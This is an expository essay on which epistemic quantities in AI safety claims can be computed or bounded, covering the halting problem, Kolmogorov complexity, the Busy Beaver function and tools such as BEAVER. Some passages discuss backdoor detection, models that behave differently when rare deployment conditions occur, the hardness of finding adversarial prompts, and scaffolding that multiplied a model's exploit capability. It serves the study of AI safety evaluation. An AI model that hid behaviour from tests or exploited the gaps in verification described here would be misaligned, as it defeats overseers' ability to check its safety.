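# Computable and Incomputable Epistemic Quantities in the Verification of AI Safety Claims

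## What an epistemic quantity is and when one is computable

An epistemic quantity is a number meant to express how much someone knows or how uncertain they are, such as a probability, an entropy, an error bound or a complexity. Many arguments that an AI system is safe rest on a statement about such a number, for instance that the probability of a harmful answer is below one in a million. A threshold claim is a statement that a quantity is above or below a given value for a given system. Whether anyone can check a threshold claim depends partly on the evidence and partly on mathematics, because some epistemic quantities have no general method of calculation. Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, classifies quantities by what a mechanical procedure can determine about them.

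### Four examples

A system's failure rate is the probability that it gives a wrong output on an input from a stated source. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 questions from the source and the system gets 3 wrong. The tester can compute the observed failure rate by dividing 3 by 1,000, which gives 0.3 per cent. This is only an estimate of the failure rate over everything the source might produce.

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. The formula is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible outcomes x and measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since "heads" is usually the right guess. A language model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers has 2 bits. Entropy is easy to calculate once the probabilities are known, but the model's 2 bits describe only its own distribution, which may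 not match the world.

A posterior probability is the probability of a hypothesis after someone has taken new evidence into account. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 per cent probability that a model contains a hidden backdoor, and has a scanner that flags 80 per cent of backdoored models and 5 per cent of clean ones. If the scanner flags this model, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 per cent. The calculation is simple because there are only two hypotheses and the auditor has figures for the starting probability and both flag rates.

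The last example is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string on a fixed universal machine. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, introduces it through file compression. A compression program uses regularities in a file to write a shorter file, from which another program can rebuild the original. A string of a million zeros shrinks to a line of code, but a record of a million coin tosses almost never shrinks much. No method calculates K for every string.

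### Algorithms and the halting problem

To claim that no method exists, we need an exact definition of a method. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a clerk could follow step by step without using judgement. Alan Turing made this precise in 1936 with an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of cells. At each step the machine reads one symbol, and a fixed table determines what it writes, which state it enters and whether it moves left or right. Other logicians proposed very different definitions, but all of them proved equivalent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004). The Church-Turing thesis is that these definitions capture everything a person would call a mechanical method. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "mechanical method" is an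 informal idea, but mathematicians accept it. Whether a quantity is computable therefore does not depend on the programming language or the chip.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm solves it. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives a version of the usual proof. Suppose there were a checker that always answered correctly. We could then write a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses the checker to determine whether p would stop when given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop; if the answer is no, q stops at once. When q runs on its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so no such checker exists.

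(Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu find neither the halting problem nor this argument there. Turing proved closely related problems undecidable, Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and the phrase "halting problem" appears in Martin Davis's book of 1958. They settle on a qualified credit to Turing.)

Running a program long enough will confirm that it stops, if it does, but can never confirm that it runs forever, since it might still stop at the next step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody could tell whether such a search would end. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never would.

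### Approaching a value from one side, from both, or from neither

Most epistemic quantities are real numbers with endless decimals, so computing one means approximating it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out the standard grades of computability. Let f(x) be the quantity for input x, and let φ(x, k) be an algorithm's guess at f(x) at stage k.

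A quantity f is computable if some algorithm φ, given any x and k, produces a guess φ(x, k) guaranteed to lie within 1/k of f(x). A user can therefore choose any precision, and the algorithm will reach it and stop. (Wyeth and colleagues call this "estimable" because they find "computable" ambiguous.) A quantity is lower semicomputable if the guesses never decrease as k grows and converge to f(x), but without indicating how close they are. It is upper semicomputable if they converge in the same way but never increase. It is limit computable if the guesses converge but may move in either direction, so nobody knows whether the current guess is too high or too low, or when to stop.

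The halting problem gives an example of each incomputable grade. Suppose a program's score is 1 if it eventually stops and 0 if it never does. We can approximate the score by running the program, guessing 0 while it is still running and changing the guess to 1 if it stops. The guess can only rise, so the score is lower semicomputable. One minus the score is upper semicomputable. If we subtract one program's score from another's, the guess starts at 0, may rise to 1 when one program stops, and may return to 0 when the other does. It settles after at most two changes, but an observer generally can't tell when it has settled.

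The length of a string's shortest description is upper semicomputable. A procedure can run every program up to a certain length for k steps each and keep the shortest one that has produced the string so far. As k increases, the length of that program can only fall or stay the same. But Vitányi (2020) points out in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that no procedure can decide in general whether a shorter program remains to be found.

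These grades determine which threshold claims a computation can support. The table follows one in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). "Yes" means that whenever the claim is true, some finite computation shows it. Each row covers only quantities that fit no stricter grade, since every computable quantity also meets the looser definitions.

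| The quantity is | Can a finite computation confirm "value above t"? | Can a finite computation confirm "value below t"? |
|---|---|---|
| computable | yes | yes |
| lower semicomputable | yes | in general, no |
| upper semicomputable | in general, no | yes |
| limit computable | in general, no | in general, no |

Leike and Hutter list a stronger result for computable quantities, that an algorithm can decide whether the claim is true or false. Under the definition by precision, the one exception is when the value equals the threshold t exactly. Every approximation then allows values on both sides of t, so the computation never settles whether the value is above, below or equal to t. A claim avoids this problem if it leaves some margin between the value and the threshold.

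The table also shows why an incomputable quantity has at most one good side. If one algorithm approaches a number from below and another approaches it from above, the number is computable, because we can run both until the gap between them is smaller than the precision required. *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (2026) restates this fact in its survey of such numbers. An incomputable quantity can still have a valid bound on its bad side, but no algorithm can produce bounds on that side that are guaranteed to converge to the value.

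Even when two quantities can each be approximated from below, their difference or ratio may not be approximable from either side. The subtraction of halting scores showed this for differences, and Solomonoff's universal prior, a probability that gives more weight to strings with shorter programs, shows it for ratios. The prior is lower semicomputable, but Leike and Hutter prove that the corresponding conditional probability, a ratio of two of its values, is only limit computable. A claim about a difference or ratio may therefore be as hard to confirm as those in the worst row of the table, even if both quantities can be approximated from below.

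Some quantities are even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter show that, on some universal machines, a variant of the universal prior that ignores programs with only finite output is not even limit computable, meaning that no ordinary algorithm produces guesses that converge to it. They regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for any ideal model, since an ideal that no machine can approach is of no practical use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses another incomputable quantity, the Legg-Hutter score. This proposed measure of machine intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Because the score is not computable, there would be no general procedure for checking a promise to keep a system's score below some level.

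### Single values

An incomputable quantity can still be known in particular cases. Incomputability is a property of a function over infinitely many inputs, and means that no single algorithm gets all of them right. Each single value is trivially computable. For any one string, K is some whole number, perhaps 412, and the program "print 412" prints it. Similarly, for a particular program and input, either "print yes" or "print no" correctly answers whether the program halts. Knowing which of these trivial programs is the right one requires a proof.

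The Busy Beaver function shows how much work such a proof can take. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can make before it halts, if it starts on a tape of zeros. S is incomputable, because anyone who could compute it could solve the halting problem for these machines. They could run a machine for S(n) + 1 steps and know that if it was still running, it would never halt. But a single halting machine is enough to prove a lower bound on S(n). A competition in Dortmund in 1983 produced a five-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps.

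That was the true value of S(5), but nothing in the search showed that it was. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove it. The proof came in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs et al., 2025) describes it. It covers 181,385,789 machines, and Coq, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, verified all of it. Since no general test for halting exists, the collaboration wrote many partial tests, each of which works on a large family of machines. Thirteen machines could not be settled by any of these tests and needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many for anyone to have found the loop by running the machine.

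Such efforts do not always end. Blanchard and colleagues also report a machine with 748 states that halts only if it finds a contradiction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. If that theory is consistent, its axioms are not enough to prove the value of S(748). The value is still a definite whole number, and some program prints it.

A single real number can be incomputable, because computing it means being able to give its value to any number of decimal places, which amounts to answering infinitely many questions. Its value to any fixed number of places is a finite string, which some program prints. A threshold claim with a margin needs only finitely many places, so an incomputability theorem does not by itself refute the claim for a particular system.

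### Incomputable, intractable, and undetermined by the data

People who say that a quantity "cannot be computed" often mean that it is intractable, which means that computing it would take too long. Suppose a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and a mechanical rule marks each answer right or wrong. An algorithm could find the chatbot's exact failure rate over all prompts of 100 tokens (word fragments) by running every prompt and counting the failures. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ such prompts, so nobody will ever finish unless someone finds a shortcut that exploits the structure of that particular system. The failure rate is still computable, and a better method could make the computation feasible.

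Strictly speaking, the halting problem does not arise for real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with finite memory and no outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, and in the second case it repeats itself forever. But a memory of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so the question of whether the machine halts is computable in principle but intractable in practice.

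A quantity can also be impossible to work out because the available data do not determine it. Suppose a system passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, and we want to know its failure rate on all future inputs from the same source. The result is consistent with a rate of zero, but also with a rate of 1 in 2,000, at which the system would pass all 1,000 tests about 61 per cent of the time. More tests would narrow the range, but because the problem is missing information, a faster computer would not help, nor would a machine that could solve the halting problem.

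## How to tell whether a safety claim can be checked

A safety claim can be hard to check because its quantity is incomputable, intractable or undetermined by the data, or because nobody has defined the quantity at all. Each problem calls for a different response. Five steps identify which of them a claim faces and what evidence could still support it:

1. Write the claim as a threshold claim.
2. List everything its definition ranges over.
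3. Name the obstacle.
4. Ask which direction a finite computation can confirm.
5. Choose a surrogate that errs on the safe side.

A surrogate is a computable measure that someone uses in place of one they cannot compute.

### The five steps

The claim "this language model does not leak private email addresses" contains no number, so nobody can yet say what would confirm it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested a more exact version on five models with public weights. Each prompt contained five names with email addresses from the public Enron archive, followed by another person's name. A prompt counted as safe if this threshold claim was true: "for this model and this prompt, the probability that a response of up to 16 tokens contains any of 3,294 listed addresses is at most 0.1". The exact wording exposes choices that were hidden in the original claim, including a generous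 limit of 10 per cent and the exclusion of any address missing from the list.

The second step is to list what the definition ranges over or depends on. This may be all programs, all inputs, an unknown probability distribution, or a specification, meaning a rule for which outputs are correct or safe for each input. Words like "any", "never", "can" and "in use" often hide one of these. The leak claim ranges over every possible response, of which there are about 10⁸⁰ with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It also depends on a specification, the list of addresses. It does not involve an unknown distribution, because anyone with the weights can compute the probability of each next token. A claim about the prompts users will send next year would involve one.

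This list usually points to the obstacle. A missing specification is worth checking for first, because neither computing power nor data can make up for it. Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Every evaluation of harmfulness therefore has to adopt a rule that a program can apply, and its results hold only relative to that rule.

A quantity may be incomputable if its definition ranges over all programs, with no limit on their running time. Adding a time limit often makes it computable. A range over a huge but finite set, like the 10⁸⁰ responses, suggests that the quantity is intractable.

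If the definition involves an unknown distribution, the obstacle is missing data. More tests usually help, but only if they resemble the conditions of use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models whose behaviour depends on an internal condition that is rare in testing and common in use. If the expected number of tests in which the condition occurs stays small, no evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk in use. For example, if the condition occurs in 1 test in 10,000, a run of 1,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

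The fourth step is to determine which answer a finite computation could confirm. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) defines a claim as verifiable if some method never accepts it wrongly and eventually accepts it whenever it is true. A claim is refutable if its negation is verifiable, and decidable if it is both verifiable and refutable. "Some input causes a failure" is verifiable as long as each input is easy to check, because a search can stop at the first failure. Most safety claims have the form "no input causes a failure", which is therefore refutable, but checking inputs one by one never confirms it if there are infinitely many.

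Random samples never rule anything out completely, so for statistical claims Genin and Kelly allow a small chance of error. Their example is the hypothesis that a coin lands heads with probability exactly 0.5. Data can refute it but not verify it, since a coin with a tiny bias would produce almost the same data. For the same reason, tests cannot verify that a failure rate is exactly zero. They can verify that it is below 1 in 1,000 if the true rate is lower and there are enough tests.

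The last step is to find a surrogate, a quantity that a computer can calculate and whose errors never make the system look safer than it is. For a claim that a risk is below some threshold, the surrogate must never be lower than the true risk. If the surrogate is below the threshold, so is the risk. An inaccurate surrogate can cause a false alarm by exceeding the threshold when the risk does not.

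Wadhwa and colleagues' program, BEAVER, calculates bounds of this kind. It explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most probable, and adds up the probabilities of those it has classified. Suppose it has found clean responses with a total probability of 0.93 and leaks with a total of 0.02. The remaining 0.05 could be all leaks or none, so the probability of a leak lies between 0.02 and 0.07, and the prompt is safe by the 10 per cent standard. If the threshold falls between the two bounds, the program leaves the prompt open. In a separate task on insecure code, with completions of up to 32 tokens, it classified 103 of 300 prompts as risky for the model Qwen3-4B and 54 as safe, and left 143 open, taking about two minutes per prompt. "Open" is a good result to report, and I would trust a method more for reporting it.

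A safety claim needs an upper bound on risk, but many surrogates give only a lower bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also search the tree of responses, but they add up the probabilities of only the harmful ones they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it can show that a model is dangerous, but a low total doesn't show that the model is safe.

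Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same problem, since a better method might reveal more capability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating their results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative margin. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), the argument that a model is too weak to do harm is likewise conservative only if the developer shows a large margin of safety. But the size of the margin is a matter of judgement, and no theorem guarantees that it is enough. Sometimes even the direction of the error is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it unclear whether current chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk, and a threshold claim can't rest on such a result alone.

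### Eight quantities

The table applies the procedure to eight quantities, with t as the threshold. The entries for Kolmogorov complexity follow from results that Vitányi reviews, and those for the universal prior follow from results by Leike and Hutter.

| Quantity | What it ranges over | Main obstacle | Confirm "above t"? | Confirm "below t"? | Surrogate and its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
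| Halting of an arbitrary program (1 if it halts, 0 if not; t = ½) | all programs, any running time | incomputable | yes, by running it | in general, no | partial tests that answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown"; they leave cases open |
| Kolmogorov complexity of a string | all programs | incomputable | in general, no | yes | length of a compressed file plus its decompressor; never too low |
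| Universal prior of a string | all programs | incomputable | yes | in general, no | sum over the programs found so far; never too high |
| Entropy of a known finite distribution | the listed outcomes | none | yes | yes | none needed |
| Worst-case error over finitely many inputs | every admissible input; a specification | usually intractable | yes, with one bad enough input | in principle; often out of reach | upper bound from a formal proof; never too low |
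| Failure rate on a fixed test distribution | everything the source may produce; a specification | not fixed by the data | yes, at a stated confidence | yes, at a stated confidence | upper end of a confidence interval; rarely too low |
| Posterior over finitely many hypotheses | the listed hypotheses, their priors and the likelihood of the evidence | none, once these are given | yes | yes | none needed |
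| Mutual information from samples | an unknown joint distribution | not fixed by the data | only for small t, at a stated confidence | not without further assumptions | high-confidence lower bound; rarely too high |

Worst-case error is the highest probability of a wrong output over all admissible inputs. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, such as how much a model's answers reveal about a secret in its training data. A privacy claim would need an upper bound on mutual information, but samples support only lower bounds, because rare outcomes missing from the sample could carry a great deal of information.

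Even the lower bounds on mutual information are weak. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that give a valid lower bound with 99 per cent confidence for any distribution. Given N samples, such a method will almost never return a bound above 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million samples, that is about 33 nats (47 bits), even if the true value is in the hundreds.

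The "none" entries cover only the calculation, since the probabilities that go into it may be wrong.

### Showing that a model can do something, and that it cannot

Suppose X is the task of writing a program that breaks into a particular test server, and a script runs each program for a minute and reports whether it got in. The claims "the model can do X" and "no prompt makes the model do X" are both threshold claims about the number of prompts that lead to a success. The first is that this number is at least 1, and the second is that it is below 1.

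The definition covers all prompts, so it needs a limit on their length. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and prompts of 100 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ prompts, or 10⁵⁰⁰. Suppose also that the answers have a maximum length and the model always picks the most probable next token, which makes it deterministic. As with the chatbot's failure rate earlier, a computer could then try every prompt, so both claims are decidable but intractable. At a million prompts per second, it would finish the two-token prompts in under three hours and the three-token prompts in about 32 years. The 100-token prompts would take 10⁴⁹⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

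One success is enough to confirm the first claim. The successful prompt is a certificate, meaning evidence about a particular case that a simple procedure can check. Here, anyone can give the prompt to the model and run the script. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success "conclusively establishes" a capability, but that performance on a test may not carry over to other settings.

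Failed attempts do not confirm the second claim unless they cover all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. Suppose a tester draws a million prompts at random and every one fails. The tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three prompts in a million succeed, but as many as 3 × 10⁴⁹⁴ prompts could still succeed. This bound also doesn't limit an attacker's success rate, because an attacker will not choose prompts at random.

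A search that avoids trying everything may work for some models, but there is good reason to doubt that one works for all. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt of limited length makes a given transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produce a given answer. This holds even for a deterministic transformer and a single question. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but a method that always decided quickly whether a working prompt exists would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof uses transformers built to encode logical puzzles, so the problem may be easier for a particular commercial model.

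The result also implies that if NP differs from coNP, as complexity theorists widely believe, some true claims that no prompt works have no short proof that a computer could check quickly. Proofs for particular models remain possible, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) identifies only a few works in formal verification that address transformers.

Whether a safety claim can be checked depends partly on whether it limits the length of the model's output. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it receives a suitable prompt and may write out as many intermediate steps as it needs. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every prompt, whether this transformer will ever finish its answer. So a claim about what a model would ever do can be incomputable when its output has no length limit,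 even if the same claim with a limit is only intractable.

Chatbots normally pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so almost any response has some tiny chance of appearing. "No prompt can produce X" is therefore usually false, and a more useful claim is that no prompt raises the probability of X above one in a million. A single occurrence of X does not refute this claim, because it may have happened by chance. Computing the exact probability for one prompt means summing over all possible responses, but a tester can use bounds like those of Nazeri and colleagues or Wadhwa and colleagues instead. Checking the claim for all prompts again involves 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts.

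Even a proof about every prompt would not cover everything people mean by "the model cannot do X", because what a model can do also depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that provides tools and organises its work. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts. Even a safety margin of ten times the measured rate would have been too small. The original 5 per cent was a sound lower bound on the capability, but it understated the limit by a factor of 20.

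A developer who has searched for prompts and found none can still report the search. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, proposes recording each conclusion with its evidence, a verdict and the boundary within which the conclusion holds. In his tests of an automated investment agent, he replaces one component at a time with a perfect version. If a replacement brings no improvement but another component could have hidden its benefit, he records the result as "unresolved". The same verdict suits a failed search for prompts, and the boundary would state which prompts and tools the testers tried and how much effort they spent.

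### Common misjudgements

An intractable problem can still be computable, though people often assume it isn't. One example is verifying neural networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes this problem as "decidable and NP-Complete", so an algorithm exists, though it may be very slow on the worst cases. *Reluplex* (2017) presented such an algorithm and used it to prove several properties of networks intended for use on board aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Someone who thought the problem was incomputable might have looked only for statistical evidence.

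These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the example gives no assurance about large systems. But the distinction between computable and incomputable quantities still matters for large systems. BEAVER can compute bounds for short responses because a model often concentrates its probability on relatively few of them, but this concentration can't make an incomputable function computable.

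People also often call an estimate a bound. McAllester and Stratos found an example in research on mutual information. A popular method trains a neural network to maximise a formula that is a lower bound on the true mutual information if its averages are known exactly. In practice, the method estimates those averages from samples, so the result can exceed the true value. The method's inventors had claimed that a moderate number of samples guarantees an accurate answer, but McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to an error in the proof.

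The alternative they propose is to estimate two entropies and subtract one from the other. They point out that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, although each entropy estimate is meant to be an upper bound. Their experiments suggest that it is still the better estimate. It can be used as an estimate in a safety claim, but a claim that needs a guaranteed upper or lower bound requires a different method.

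I worry most about treating a number as valid because it is easy to compute. Alzahrani's investment agent simulates possible returns, and a built-in check accepts or rejects each set of simulations by comparing a loss that actually occurred with the average of the worst 5 per cent of simulated losses. This comparison is simple to compute, but one observed loss doesn't show whether that average is right. The check therefore doesn't measure whether the agent has bounded its worst losses correctly, though a user might read a pass as evidence that it has. When Alzahrani bypassed the check, the agent's results did not visibly change, so the usual performance scores would not have shown that it was missing.

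BEAVER's test for toxic language raises a milder form of the same question. It counts a response as toxic if an automatic classifier scores the response, or any beginning of it, at 0.5 or higher. The bounds on the probability of such a score are sound, but they don't cover toxic responses that the classifier misses. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same classifiers. The threshold claim should therefore name the classifier, and showing that its score tracks real harm requires separate evidence, such as a comparison with human judgements.

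## Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's universal prior both treat a short program as a good explanation. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single string, and the universal prior uses program lengths to assign probabilities to what comes next. Neither is computable, but computations can approach the complexity from above and the prior from below. A computation can therefore confirm that a string's complexity is below a given threshold, or that its prior probability exceeds a given threshold.

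### Defining K

To show how much K depends on the choice of machine, Shen starts with an arbitrary decompressor, an algorithm U that turns one binary string into another. The complexity of a string x relative to U is the length of the shortest string y for which U(y) = x.

Kolmogorov's invariance theorem states that some decompressor U is optimal, meaning that for every other decompressor V there is a constant c such that no string's complexity relative to U exceeds its complexity relative to V by more than c. In the proof, U reads a program for V at the start of its input and applies it to the rest, so c is the length of that program. For any two optimal decompressors, the complexities of every string therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

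Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2018), in *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective*, quote Kolmogorov's expectation that complexities measured on different reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of that size hardly matters for the text of *War and Peace*, but it makes a threshold of 200 bits meaningless unless the machine is specified. Someone could also cheat by building a machine that prints one favoured string on the input "0" and passes everything after an initial "1" to U. This machine is still optimal and adds only one bit to the complexity of any other string, but it gives the favoured string a complexity of 1. The parties to a claim should therefore agree on the machine before anyone has seen the string.

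Kolmogorov complexity has two versions. Plain complexity allows any string to be a program, while prefix complexity requires that no program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can detect where a program ends. This requirement adds about 66 bits, plus a constant, for an incompressible gigabyte file. It also ensures that the sum of 2^−K(x) over all strings x is at most 1, so program lengths can serve as probabilities. Most authors now write C for plain and K for prefix complexity, though older papers use K and H. The theorems below hold for both versions, and K can stand for either except where "prefix" is specified.

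### Why K has no useful computable lower bound

The proof that K is incomputable resembles Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words can describe" describes that number in twelve words. Suppose a program could calculate K for every string. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, calculate K for each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least a billion bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many shorter programs. The second program must contain the first, which might take a million bits, and the number one billion, which takes 30. So a program of little more than a million bits would print a string that no program under a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the first program were much longer, we could reach the same contradiction by raising the threshold, since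 a threshold a thousand times higher takes only about ten more bits to write down.

Vitányi proves the stronger result that even an algorithm that runs forever on some strings can't always be right about K when it answers, unless it answers for only finitely many strings. Guaranteed lower bounds on K are limited for the same reason. If an algorithm produced valid lower bounds that grew without limit, a program much shorter than a billion bits could use it to find and print a string with a bound above a billion, contradicting the bound. Shen concludes that every computable lower bound on K stays below some fixed number, however complex the string is.

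Vitányi's second theorem confirms that the search that approaches K from above eventually reaches it, but he adds that for any fixed running time and any margin of error, there are infinitely many strings whose estimate is still too high by more than the margin. At every length n, there are also strings for which a program that receives the string as input still needs about log₂ n more bits to output its complexity, roughly as many as it takes to write that complexity down.

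Estimators that may err in both directions are also limited. *Extending Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) considers randomised algorithms that output 2ⁿ different strings, each with an estimate of its complexity. With high probability, the largest error is at least about n/2 bits, minus terms that grow much more slowly. For a billion strings, n is about 30, so this lower bound is at most 15 bits. The theorem rules out perfect estimators but would allow quite good ones.

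### Chaitin's theorem and claims that need a lower bound

Mathematicians found the fifth Busy Beaver value by proof, although no algorithm computes the function. Lower bounds on K can also be proved, but Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that this works only for small bounds. For any formal theory whose theorems are all true and that can express statements about K, such as formal arithmetic or set theory, there is a constant c such that the theory proves no statement "K(x) > n" with n above c. Otherwise a short program could search the theory's proofs for the first one showing that some string has a complexity above a billion, and print that string.

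Shen roughly estimates that c does not exceed 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and machine. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results. The chance that this string has complexity 100,000 or less is below one in 2^899,999, yet neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove that its complexity exceeds 100,000.

This limit matters for any safety claim that needs K to be large, including claims that use K to measure the scope of an AI system. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a developer could not have regenerated a secret test set of n bits from some short rule. No proof about the finished test set can establish a lower bound on K above c, but the auditor can give evidence about how the test set was produced. There are fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2²⁰ n-bit strings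 (about one in a million) can be shortened by more than 20 bits. If the auditor produced the test set by tossing a fair coin n times before witnesses, the claim "K is at least n − 20" has a better than 99.9999 per cent chance of being true.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies Chaitin's theorem to policies such as a minimum stopping distance for a vehicle. It encodes the input, the system's output and the policy as one string x, and shows that a formal theory cannot prove "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. The paper concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This doesn't follow, since the statement may be unprovable only because it includes the claim that K(x) > n. A verifier of stopping distances might only have to compare two numbers, which it can do however complex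 the rest of the string is.

Hasan recommends that each output instead carry its own proof of compliance. That may well be good engineering, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. But the program that checks the proofs is also a fixed verifier, so the limit on all fixed verifiers applies to it too.

### Compressed size as a surrogate

The size of a compressed file plus its decompressor is an upper bound on K, but it can be far too high. Suppose we encrypt a gigabyte of zeros with a standard cipher and a 128-bit key. A program of under 10 kilobytes can produce the result, because it needs only the cipher's code, the key and the file's length. An ordinary compressor can't shrink the encrypted file, so it gives an estimate of about a gigabyte, which is 100,000 times too high.

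A better compressor would not solve the problem unless it could break the cipher. The chance that a compressor shortens a sequence of coin tosses by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million, so a program that regularly shortened cipher output by that much would distinguish it from coin tosses, which a secure cipher is designed to prevent. Compressed size can therefore support "K is below t", but if a file doesn't shrink, that is no evidence that its complexity is high unless we know something about where it came from.

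Vitányi defends using compressors on natural data, which he assumes contain no complicated mathematical constructs like the digits of π and mainly have regularities that a good compressor finds. Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, replies that science and engineering are full of such constructs. For example, the digits of 123456789101112… follow a trivial rule, but in the long run all blocks of the same length are equally common, so a program that counts repetitions finds almost no pattern. In Zenil's view, popular compressors measure little more than Shannon entropy.

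The disagreement arises partly because people have different data in mind. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) sensibly suggests trusting standard compressors when the system that produced the data has little computing capacity, and distrusting them when it has a lot or is likely to produce pseudo-random patterns. AI systems fall into the second group. For example, a neural network's starting weights usually come from a pseudo-random generator and a short seed, so a standard compressor can't distinguish them from noise, even though a short program can generate them.

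A file's history can give a much better upper bound on its complexity than its contents can. If a training run is exactly repeatable, the training code, the data and the seed together form a program that prints the final weights. A network with 10 gigabytes of weights and 1 gigabyte of training data then has a complexity of at most a little more than 1 gigabyte, even if no compressor can shrink the weights.

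### Language models as compressors

A language model can also serve as a compressor. It assigns a probability p to each successive token, and arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to encode the text in about as many bits as the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens. If the model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, they take about 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits. *Information Capacity* (2025) reports that larger models predict text more accurately and so compress it further, but require more computation.

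*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this code length as a reproducible upper bound on K, relative to a fixed protocol that includes the model, the tokeniser and the coder. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. A bound that doesn't assume the model must count those 16 gigabytes as well as the compressed text, so for a one-megabyte document it is far larger than the document itself. The model may also have memorised the document, in which case the code is short because most of the information is in the weights. Anyone who bases a claim on such a code length should state that it is conditional on the model and name the version.

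*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses arithmetic coding to estimate a Kolmogorov-style measure of memorisation, and notes that any other compression algorithm could be used instead. Such estimates need care when they support a privacy claim, because the number of bits a model saves on a text is the difference between two code lengths, one with the model and one without it. Like the difference between two entropy estimates, it can be informative, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the model has memorised.

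### Time limits and short lists

Another approach is to replace K with a computable quantity. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a version of K restricted to programs that stay within a given limit on time and memory. A computer can calculate it by running every candidate until it finishes or exceeds the limit. The value falls towards K as the limits increase, so it is another upper bound. A finite search can also confirm that the bounded value is above some threshold, which Chaitin's theorem rules out for K itself.

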